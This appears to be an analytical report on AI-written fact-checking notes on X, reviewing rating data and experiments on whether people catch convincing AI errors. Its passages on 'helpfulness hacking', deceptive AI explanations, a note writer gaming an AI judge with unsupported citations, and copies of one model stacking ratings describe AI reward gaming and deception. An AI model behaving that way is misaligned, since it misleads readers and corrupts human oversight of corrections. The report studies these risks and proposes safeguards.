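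The Community Writer could write too few notes in some languages without anyone intending it. A post's language is one of the inputs to the model that predicts which posts will get a Helpful note. If a language has few raters, notes in that language will seldom get enough ratings, and the model may learn to skip those posts. Raters who speak the language would then have even fewer notes to rate. X could check for this by publishing the share of flagged posts that receive a note in each language.

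AI writers also cover different subjects than people do. In R Street's data, they tagged 39.4% of their notes as dealing with manipulated media, about three times the human share of 13.3%. R Street Institute attributes this to AI's natural advantage in detecting altered images. The field trial casts doubt on that explanation, because its AI writer had no clear advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. The difference may instead exist because a few developers chose to look for fake images.

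The AI writers' sources were also fairly concentrated, with ten websites supplying 30% of their links. X, Wikipedia and Reuters were at the top. R Street puts the same share for human writers at only 4%, which is probably too low because it implies that about 3% of human notes linked to X. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 17.4% cited posts there. The difference between human and AI writers may therefore be much smaller than it appears in R Street's data.

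Dependence on a few accounts also makes the programme fragile. When AI wrote about one in seven visible notes, R Street Institute warned that users would see fewer notes if productive AI accounts stopped working. If X had switched off the Community Writer in June, about half of the visible notes would have been at risk. Human writers would have replaced some of them, but probably more slowly.

In his reply to Indicator, Keith Coleman of X cited the growing number of AI notes on display. He also said that the programme's most active users appreciate AI contributors, and that X had built features for those contributors at the users' request. The requests are better evidence of support than the number of notes. But people can value the notes and still want them to come from more than a handful of operators, and Coleman didn't address that possibility.

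### R Street's case against regulation

The R Street Institute argues that the success of AI notes is a reason for governments to leave the system alone. It opposes an American version of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. It wants Congress to preserve Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It also favours a federal law that would override state rules on AI used for moderation and fact-checking, and require transparency instead.

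The argument against state rules relies on the claim that small operators, often individuals with no compliance staff, ran the most productive AI writers. This is hard to reconcile with Purnell's statement that he couldn't determine who ran the accounts. By June 2026, the largest operator was X itself, which could afford to comply with far more regulation than a hobbyist. Small developers might still need protection, but the study doesn't show how much of the output depends on them.

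R Street Institute also says that the data contradicts the European assumption that officially approved institutions are best at producing accurate information. But the study measured raters' approval, not accuracy, and it didn't compare notes with professional fact-checks. AI writers also relied on professional fact-checkers for some of their evidence, including 1,234 links to Snopes. R Street's separate constitutional argument, that government-directed fact-checking gives officials a way to pressure private speech, doesn't depend on how raters judged AI notes.

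The study also estimates that AI notes replaced between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional fact-checking work, assuming a professional would need between 20 minutes and two hours for each note, at $55.11 an hour. The totals match the cost of writing all 31,464 notes, most of which never appeared under a post. Counting only the 5,673 Helpful notes gives about $104,000 to $625,000. The low end is barely more than the $103,500 that Purnell assigns to the time raters spent on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

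One of R Street Institute's recommendations is that Congress maintain funding for federal statistical agencies. Notes disputing factual claims cited these agencies more than 3,500 times, and AI writers cited them at a higher rate than people did. A language model can find and quote an unemployment figure only if an agency has surveyed households and published the result.

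## Experiments on whether reviewers catch convincing machine errors

In experiments, researchers know in advance which of the AI's fact-checks are wrong, so they can count how often people accept them. Ratings on X can't show how many false AI notes people missed.

These experiments bear on what Li and colleagues called "helpfulness hacking", the risk that AI writers get better at pleasing raters than at being right. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that people in the *Supernotes* study rated notes selected for predicted helpfulness significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones. We can't tell from the ratings whether the selected notes were more accurate, more persuasive or both.

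### Three measures of checking

When people read an AI's verdict on a claim and then judge the claim themselves, researchers can measure how often they agree with the AI and how often they are right when it is right and when it is wrong. If people are right about 35% of the claims that the AI gets wrong, they have agreed with 65% of its errors. The gap between that 65% and how often they agree with its correct verdicts shows how well they tell correct verdicts from errors.

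Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 paid participants 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. The participants were in five groups of 16, and each group saw different material beside the claims.

| Material beside the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap in agreement |
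|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |

The last column follows from the other two. For groups that didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, "agreement" means reaching the same answer independently.

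Overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of ChatGPT's errors. If ChatGPT judges 100 claims and gets 78 right and 22 wrong, people without help judge 61% of the 78 and 49% of the 22 correctly, or about 58 claims in all. With ChatGPT's explanations, they judge 87% and 35% correctly, or about 76 claims. The study's own totals were 59% and 74%. With the explanations, people catch only about eight of ChatGPT's 22 errors, compared with about 11 without them.

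A more accurate AI would make this harder to notice. If ChatGPT were right about 95 of the 100 claims and people responded to it in the same way, their overall accuracy would be 84%, but they would still miss nearly two-thirds of its errors.

The explanations widened the gap from 10 points to 22, so people picked up some clues about which verdicts to trust. But the explanations also made people more likely to agree with ChatGPT whether it was right or wrong. Reading the Wikipedia passages widened the gap further, but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

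Participants often said they accepted a wrong explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source, or because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had often noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. For example, it rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places of death and burial. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave reviewers with fewer clues.

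### False corrections of true stories

AI writers on X label every post they choose as misleading, so when they choose an accurate one, they produce a false correction. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such corrections on 2,159 Americans. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some saw a fact-check by ChatGPT under each headline, some saw one by people, and a control group saw only the headlines.

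ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it also labeled four of the 20 true ones false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than in the control group. ChatGPT's uncertain verdicts on the other two false headlines raised belief in them by about nine percentage points.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks improved it by 18 points. The comparison puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage, because human fact-checks helped mainly by persuading people that true headlines were true, and ChatGPT gave no definite answer for 13 of the 20 true headlines. A current model with live search would be indefinite less often, but the study gives no reason to think that readers would recognize its remaining errors.

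In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), participants' accuracy in judging headlines fell by 14 percentage points after they read AI explanations written to deceive. X's AI writers have no known instructions to deceive, but training on raters' approval could teach them some of the same persuasive habits.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

More recent experiments have looked for ways to help people catch these errors. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 paid participants each saw eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model. Half of the verdicts were wrong by design. For each claim, participants could open two documents before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

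Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gap of about 38 points is wider than any in the study by Si and colleagues, but the two tasks differ. By choosing "Do more research", a cautious person can turn down a wrong verdict without knowing the right answer. Participants also turned down more than a quarter of the correct verdicts.

The participants read more than people usually do. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed the AI's links to outside websites only 10–28% of the time. Notes on X also rely on links, so raters there can't get to the evidence as easily as these participants could. X could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage from the source beneath each proposed note.

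Participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score opened all the evidence more often (83%) than those who also read an explanation (55–57%). A good summary seems to make people feel they don't need to read the source, and Community Notes may have the same effect because they are summaries too.

Warren and colleagues gave every group access to the evidence, so their experiment can't show how much it helped. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied that access. They asked paid raters to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, a task closer to rating an AI note than judging a headline is. One group had no AI help, while nine others received different kinds of help from an AI assistant that had searched the web. The groups averaged 72 people, and all raters could do their own research online.

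The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and gave the right verdict 60.5% of the time. One group of raters saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict. When the assistant's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for unaided raters.

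Other groups also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy rose to 84–86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help. Si and colleagues found the same pattern with a much older model.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result. Its 308 participants answered difficult questions with the help of AI responses, some of which were wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources thus seem to help people check an AI's answer, whereas its explanations mainly make them more likely to accept it.

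In a later round at DeepMind with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Many of X's contributors have rated hundreds of notes, so an assistant that helps beginners might make these contributors less accurate.

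### Letting two AIs argue

Li and colleagues suggested another aid for raters, in which one AI argues against a note, looking for misused sources and counter-evidence, while another defends it. The rater then decides which made the better case. AI safety researchers call this method debate and hope it will let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 paid participants held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

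Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Combining the study's results by whether the adviser was right shows that a correct adviser raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while a wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%.

Debate looks good here partly because the single adviser was wrong so often. Suppose it had been right 78% of the time, like ChatGPT in the earlier study, and people had responded in the same way. Their accuracy would have been:

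(0.78 × 84%) + (0.22 × 37%) = 74%

That beats the 70% they achieved with debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the AI adviser is right about 70% of the time. When the adviser is right more often than that, debate lowers overall accuracy but still offers some protection against the AI's mistakes. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off when they showed participants ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim. These participants were much more accurate than people who read a single explanation when ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong (56% against 35%), but less accurate when it was right (73% against 87%).

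The tradeoff may be worthwhile for notes. If raters reject a good note, the post stays as it was and another writer can try again, whereas approving a false one means X shows a false correction to everyone who sees the post.

Jain and colleagues had less success with debate. They showed raters two complete AI analyses that reached opposite verdicts, with no further exchange. The analyses did no harm when the assistant was wrong, but they didn't help when the assistant was right, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored them. Rahman's participants could ask questions and spent about 11 minutes on each session. At that pace, the ten ratings a note usually needs would take nearly two hours of volunteers' time. X might reserve debates for notes close to the threshold on widely seen posts.

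### Trust in text labelled as AI-written

A label marking text as machine-written would be a much easier aid to provide, and X already shows one on its rating form. Studies of such labels have found small or no effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults thought an article less accurate when it was labelled. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that arguments about public policy changed people's opinions as much with the label as without it. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a study in *New Media & Society* that reached a similar conclusion about fact-checks.

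In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), the researchers varied the real author and the stated author separately.

| Real author | Average trust when labelled human | Average trust when labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label reduced trust slightly, but the model's writing raised it by more, so people trusted correctly labeled text from the model more than correctly labeled human text. If notes work the same way, the purple text on X's rating form won't cancel out the appeal of well-written AI notes.

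Stronger warnings may not do much better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to side with them. A plain AI label made no measurable difference. Warnings about the chatbot's flattery or its effects slightly reduced people's trust in it but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. Personal advice is very different from fact-checking, since people may want a chatbot to take their side and have no source to consult.

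A label on AI notes helps only if it prompts raters to check them. If it only lowered trust, making raters 10% less likely to approve every AI note, they would reject more false notes and more true ones, and would be no better at telling them apart. Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, which is encouraging, but those participants may be more careful in general.

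### Audits of real notes

In Allen and colleagues' study of COVID-19 vaccine notes, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205 human-written notes from the year after December 2022, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024).

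*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined human-written health notes from data up to August 2025, including 634 that raters had judged Helpful and 634 that raters had judged Not Helpful. GPT-4.1 checked whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. Only 75.2% of the Helpful notes passed both tests. About 11% cited irrelevant sources, and another 14% misrepresented relevant ones.

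Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes in that last group to find the causes. Some notes made claims the source didn't support, others misread the source, and others drew a broader conclusion than it allowed.

The two audits are compatible because they tested different things. One note in *Beyond the Crowd* disputed a post claiming that the American Heart Association had found irreversible heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to a general page about heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. A doctor could call such a note accurate even though its link doesn't support it.

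The second audit is better evidence on rubber-stamping. Raters who approved a note with an irrelevant link either knew the answer already or didn't read the source. Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. They may be right, but they didn't compare approval of fluent and clumsy notes that state the same facts. In their data, verdicts did partly follow the quality of the sourcing, since only 44.3% of the notes that raters rejected passed both tests.

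Wu and colleagues also had AI models write new notes on the same posts. When OpenAI's o3 found its own sources, 94.2% of its notes for posts that had Helpful human notes passed both tests. This is a good sign for AI writers, but the judge was another OpenAI model, and the new notes never appeared on X.

Nobody seems to have published an independent accuracy audit of the AI notes that X displays, or an experiment that plants false AI notes among true ones. The Community Writer had about 3,500 Helpful notes in four weeks of June 2026. If they were as accurate as the vaccine notes, about 70 would be partially accurate and 18 inaccurate. The real numbers could be much higher or lower.

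### Paid participants and volunteer raters

Most participants in these experiments did not know the subject well and had to judge every claim they were shown. Contributors on X can skip notes on subjects they know nothing about. They may also have a motive to check, since someone who supports a politician corrected by a note has good reason to open the link and look for a mistake. We might therefore expect contributors to catch more errors than paid participants.

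People who choose what to check may also judge it less accurately. DeVerna and colleagues let some participants decide whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. About half viewed them for most headlines, and the rest viewed only a handful. When participants looked, they were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, since people may have looked up headlines they already found plausible. But the result shows that people who choose what to examine can differ a great deal from a random sample. Volunteers also have no payment or time limit to keep them on a task, so some may approve a note without reading the evidence that a paid participant would have read.

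X also combines many ratings. This should help if most raters are more likely than not to spot an error, but it makes the result worse when a note is convincing enough to fool most of them. Suppose 11 people vote independently on a false note and the majority decides. If each has a 35% chance of approving it, close to the rate at which Warren's participants used wrong verdicts, the note passes about 15% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, as with ChatGPT's wrong explanations, it passes about 85% of the time.

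Real raters don't err independently either. In Jain's first experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled many raters at once, and a persuasive AI note could do the same.

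The bridging algorithm also requires agreement across viewpoints, which none of these experiments required. Rahman's results suggest that false arguments can sometimes persuade people on both sides. A wrong adviser cut accuracy from 64% to 29% among participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 and from 58% to 47% among sceptics. However, these groups differed in their trust in science, not necessarily in party, and each person judged alone. A closer test would let real contributors choose which notes to rate from a pool of true and false AI notes, then run X's public scoring code on their ratings to see how many false notes it labelled Helpful.

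## Too few ratings, and the use of AI judges

In the experiments, somebody judged every claim, but on X volunteers choose what to rate, and most notes never get a decision. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that, of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% were rated Helpful and 87.1% were still undecided by June 2026.

DiResta writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that about 87% of notes never receive enough ratings for a decision. A shortage of ratings explains only part of that figure. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of undecided notes lack the ten or so ratings needed for Helpful status. If the same share holds for the 87.1% of notes without a decision, about 47% of all notes are short of ratings, and another 40% have ten or more but still no verdict. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't settle that second group, mostly because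 raters disagree or their approval comes from one side.

Contributors supply plenty of ratings. R Street Institute counted 33.6 million ratings on the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, an average of 79 per note. But the ratings are concentrated on a minority of notes, partly because popular posts reach more contributors. Giving ten more ratings to each of the 7,040 AI notes that the institute considers under-reviewed would take 70,400 ratings, or 0.2% of the total.

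The institute therefore recommends priority routing, which would direct raters first to notes by writers with high verdict success rates. X already does something similar by giving top writers priority in the notifications that ask contributors to rate notes. Routing by past success would save ratings, but new writers would wait longer for their notes to be rated, and established AI accounts would gain most. X could instead ask raters from whichever side has not yet rated a note, since the scoring formula holds back notes that only one side has approved.

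Deciding a note's status on fewer ratings would be risky, because early verdicts often don't last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their Helpful status.

### Why AI notes use fewer ratings

R Street Institute estimates that AI writers used 304 ratings for each Helpful note and human writers used 908. These figures are the average number of ratings per note divided by the share of notes that became Helpful.

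| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings per note | 54.8 | 81.3 |
| Became Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

The AI notes' higher success rate accounts for a difference of about two to one, and their fewer ratings per note account for a further difference of about 1.5 to one. R Street Institute also points to the ratings on people's rejected notes, but these are only 3.4% of all ratings on human notes. Without them, the human figure would still be about 877. Most of the ratings that led to no Helpful note went to undecided notes.

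The human figure also includes notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which make up 17.6% of human notes. X doesn't publish these notes, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, so ratings on them can't produce a visible correction. If they received an average number of ratings and none counted as Helpful, leaving them out would lower the human figure from 908 to about 750.

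The choice of posts matters more. In the three-month field trial, AI and human notes on the posts that one AI writer had selected received 108,169 ratings in total, and about 240 of the human notes became Helpful. Even if all of those ratings had gone to human notes, that would be 451 ratings per Helpful note, half of R Street's figure. The real number must be lower, since many of the ratings went to AI notes. Human notes therefore seem to need far fewer ratings per Helpful note on posts that a machine has picked as promising.

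An AI writer that avoids divisive posts saves volunteers' time. But the difference between 304 and 908 ratings doesn't mean X would save two-thirds of its ratings if AI writers took over the posts people now write about, because the AI writers would then have to cover the divisive posts too.

### Whether AI is driving people away

Even a well-organised rating system needs people to stay. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, whose data runs to 1 June 2026, reports that about 605,000 people are active in a month. About 40,000 of them write at least one note, and the rest, roughly 14 for each writer, only rate. Since 2024, the top 1% of writers have written 36% of all Helpful notes, so losing a few hundred of them could do more harm than losing thousands of occasional writers.

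The trend is harder to establish. Indicator reported between 30,000 and 40,000 monthly writers throughout 2024 and a mostly downward trend in 2025. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* later reported that the number of writers fell by 8.4% in 2025, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the number of raters active each month and the number of ratings stayed roughly flat over the two years to October 2025. They call this stagnation because the programme had opened to many more people by then.

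R Street Institute concludes that AI writers did not appear to displace human ones, because people kept writing about as many notes each month. Their total for March 2026 was lower, at 54,433, but the data stops on the 23rd, and at that pace they would have written more than 70,000 by the end of the month.

These findings are compatible. Indicator compares 2025 with 2024, but R Street's count begins in September 2025, after much of the decline. The number of notes can also hold steady while the number of writers falls, if the remaining writers write more. The decline began before X admitted any AI writers, so they can't have started it. They may have added to it since, but R Street's data ends before AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes, when they would be more likely to displace human writers.

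Another kind of AI, Grok, may have drawn people away earlier. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok launched on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. People can ask Grok for a quick answer instead of waiting for ten raters.

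But three months is a short period on which to base a projection, and other events could have affected the result. In May 2025, for example, notes briefly disappeared from X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Grok was integrated in about March, so the outage probably fell within the three months that Zhou and Hou studied.

AI notes could also discourage human writers indirectly, by taking up raters' attention. Fewer human notes would then become Helpful, and writers whose notes never appear may give up. Indicator reported in 2025 that having a first note published made people 5% more likely to write another. The finding came from an early version of the *Threats* paper, which Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis wrote with two academics. They compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for Helpful status with those who just missed it.

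The revised *Threats* paper no longer supports a firm conclusion. It estimates a gain of 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 23.5. About 69% of the newcomers who just missed the threshold wrote again anyway. The comparison covers only writers and their first notes, so it can't show whether years of unpublished notes discourage people or whether raters leave when their ratings have no effect.

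### Reusing approved notes

One way to save ratings is to use an approved note more than once. X can already match a note to other posts that contain the same image, video or link, as de la Fuente and colleagues describe. If raters approve a note saying that our flood photograph is years old, X can show it under every copy without asking anyone to rate it again.

This works best when the mistake is in the image itself, as with a doctored picture. A real photograph can also appear in an honest post. If a local newspaper republished the flood picture with the right date, a note warning that it doesn't show yesterday's storm would be pointless or confusing. Raters approved the note for one post, so their approval applies to a new post only if that post makes the same claim.

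The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which certifies fact-checkers, wants AI to match approved notes and professional fact-checks to similar claims, even when the words differ. Such matching would reach many more posts, but a model would have to determine whether two claims are the same. "Pratt got no votes in this update" and "Pratt got few votes in this update" are nearly identical, yet a correction of one may not apply to the other. X could have raters check a random sample of matches, which would take far fewer ratings than checking them all.

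Matching also needs an approved note. It could have put one correction under all 29 posts about the Los Angeles count, but raters hadn't approved any notes on them.

### Fact-checkers as verifiers

The EFCSN also proposes that professionals check the crowd's notes, so that urgent ones can skip the vote. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) describes this plan and a "fast lane" that would give notes by certified fact-checkers automatic approval or priority. Platforms would pay fact-checkers fairly and leave them editorially independent. The network's members would therefore benefit from the plan, but it may still be a good one.

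Nobody has to establish whether a note is true, and this weakness appears throughout the evidence on ratings. Professional checks would address it and would also help where raters are deadlocked. A fact-checker with access to the county's results could have approved one of the 51 accurate corrections in Los Angeles within hours.

The amount of work depends on whether professionals check notes before or after the vote. Writers produced about 6,700 Helpful notes in four weeks, an estimate based on the Community Writer's Helpful notes in June 2026. At R Street's assumed 20 minutes to two hours per note, checking them all would occupy between 14 and 84 full-time fact-checkers. Several large companies could afford that, although the team would need to cover many languages. Writers proposed roughly 90,000 notes in the same four weeks, and checking all of those before the vote would occupy between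 190 and 1,150 people, so professionals would have to pick out the urgent ones.

Mündges contrasts the 900 notes that Meta displayed in its first six months in the United States with about 35 million Facebook posts that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union over a similar period. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta can attach one fact-check to many copies of a post. Much of the difference may come from matching copies to existing fact-checks, a method Meta could also use for notes.

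The main objection is that skipping the vote would put an authority back in charge of what readers see, which Community Notes was meant to avoid. X could instead have professionals check only the notes that raters have already approved and send back any that misstate a source. Contributors would still choose which corrections appear, and a false AI note would have to get past a professional who reads the cited source. But this wouldn't help when raters are deadlocked over a note, and some readers would resent even a limited veto.

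### How closely AI judges agree with people

AI judges would be much cheaper than professionals. X doesn't let AI accounts rate notes, but the R Street Institute discusses AI raters in its recommendations. Researchers already use language models to judge notes that other models write, and some have compared these judges with people.

Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, built a note writer that uses the backlog of undecided notes. It looks at a post and any undecided notes on it, works out what is missing or disputed, searches for information on those points and writes a new note. It produced notes for 99% of 488 test posts about US politics. A simpler method that summarises existing notes, adapted from *Supernotes*, could work on only 54%, because the others had no undecided notes to summarise.

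GPT-5.2 then scored notes from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness. For 300 notes, its scores had a correlation of 0.449 with people's helpfulness ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5.2 and the human ratings would agree on which of two random notes is more helpful about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

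That is enough to compare two note-writing systems over hundreds of notes, since random errors largely cancel out. GPT-5.2 preferred GitSearch to an ordinary web search by 0.34 points with one model, and people preferred it by 0.43 points. But the errors won't cancel out if the judge consistently favours one system's style, so Singh and colleagues sensibly treat human ratings as their main evidence.

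A correlation of 0.449 might also be high enough to use the judge to decide which notes raters see first. The half of the notes that the judge prefers would contain about 65% of the more helpful ones. Making the other 35% wait is tolerable if raters eventually reach them, but otherwise unfair. The correlation is too low for the judge to approve or reject individual notes. However, some of the judge's disagreement with raters may come from raters' inconsistency with each other. To estimate how much, we would need to know how well one person's ratings predict another's.

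The set-up also gave GPT-5.2 help that it wouldn't have on X. For each post, it compared the new note with a human-written note that raters had already found Helpful, but a post that needs an AI rater usually has no such note. GPT-5.2 couldn't search the web, so it could miss an error in a note that agreed with the information it had.

*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement. Its system, EvoNote, writes notes on health posts and stores lessons from each attempt for later use. A judge based on GPT-4.1 first checks whether a note's evidence is relevant and correctly represented, and whether the note's style is helpful. If two notes get the same result, the judge compares how understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy they are.

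When people saw the judge's reasons, they considered its verdict accurate in 98 of 100 comparisons. In a blind test, the judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91% of the time. The blind figure is more reliable, because the experiments on AI explanations found that people accept an AI's verdict more readily after reading its reasoning. The 91% isn't directly comparable with GitSearch's 0.449, since choosing between two notes is easier than scoring each one, especially if one is clearly worse.

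The judge preferred EvoNote's notes to human ones 89.6% of the time. But raters on X had rejected half of the human notes in the test. Even if EvoNote's notes beat all of those, they must also have beaten at least 79% of the Helpful ones, which is still impressive if the judge is right. The judge also found 82.0% of EvoNote's notes helpful on posts where the crowd had reached no verdict, so its judgments there couldn't be compared with the crowd's.

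Neither judge predicted whether raters with opposing views would agree. *Supernotes* came closer in 2025 by using simulated raters with different viewpoints to choose among drafts. Participants liked the chosen notes, but picking a good draft from several is easier than deciding whether any should appear. X's filters use similar predictions, and most of the notes that pass them still don't become Helpful.

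### When the judge and the writer learn from the same ratings

An AI judge could become less reliable once writers adapt to it. Suppose 80% of past notes that cited a news agency were rated Helpful, mainly because careful writers tend to cite news agencies. A judge trained on those ratings learns to favour such links. A writer trained to score well with the judge then adds one to every note, even when the article doesn't support the claim. The judge still gives these notes high scores because they resemble notes that people rated Helpful in the past.

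Only new human ratings, or a fact-check, would reveal the problem. If X used the AI judge to replace human ratings, it would have fewer of the ratings it needed to find the mistake. And if it trained the next judge on the current judge's approvals, the mistake would become part of the data meant to show what people found helpful.

EvoNote contains a small version of this loop. It learns from a judge that assesses its work on the same four qualities as the final test, so some of its high score may come from learning what the test measures. The blind human check makes it unlikely that this explains the whole score, but reviewers who apply the same four criteria could miss the same problems as the judge.

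The scoring formula would give AI raters disproportionate influence. A model designed to be neutral would probably agree with the left and the right about equally, so the algorithm would give it a rater factor near zero. Nearly all of its approval would then go into a note's score, as it does for a newcomer. X requires more than one rating, but an operator could meet the minimum by running ten copies of the same model, all supplying the same opinion. X would at least have to count the copies as a single rater.

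AI raters could also change which people have influence. Contributors earn the right to write notes through a score that rises when their ratings match the eventual verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that this may push them to rate as they expect the majority to. A model trained to predict verdicts would score very well. If its ratings helped decide the verdicts, a person who spotted an error that the model missed would lose points for a correct rating. After enough such disagreements, X's filter on raters' records could remove all of that person's ratings.

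X could limit these risks by setting aside a random sample of notes that only people rate. Five hundred notes a month with 20 ratings each would use 10,000 ratings, about 0.2% of the monthly total in R Street's data. If the AI judge's verdicts increasingly differed from people's, X would know that writers had learned to exploit the judge. Fact-checkers would still need to examine some of the sample, because people and the judge could make the same mistake.

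### What readers are told about who decided

Notes on X appear under the words "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". De la Fuente and colleagues think this wording is a large part of why people trust notes, because it presents them as help from other readers and lets people judge for themselves. The wording is already only loosely accurate when an AI writes a note and people approve it, although readers still decided that the context was worth adding. It would be false if AI raters supplied the deciding approvals.

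If an AI only chose which notes raters see first, people would still decide whether to approve them, but the AI would influence which notes they considered. X would need to publish how it orders the queue, since readers won't see a note that never reaches the top, just as they won't see a rejected one. Professional verification would move some authority to named organisations. Readers who distrust fact-checkers might object, but they would know who was responsible for a mistake, which they wouldn't if an unidentified model had approved the note.

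Many people may not mind an AI deciding whether a note is right. Indicator cites research estimating that users asked Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, to check claims on X almost 1.4 million times between March and September 2025. But some of those requests were jokes, and people who ask a chatbot a question may not accept its correction of a post they agree with. X could get the same notes approved in different ways, then show them to random groups of readers with different accurate labels, such as "approved by readers" or "approved by an AI model". It could then measure whether people who agreed with the original post believed the correction.
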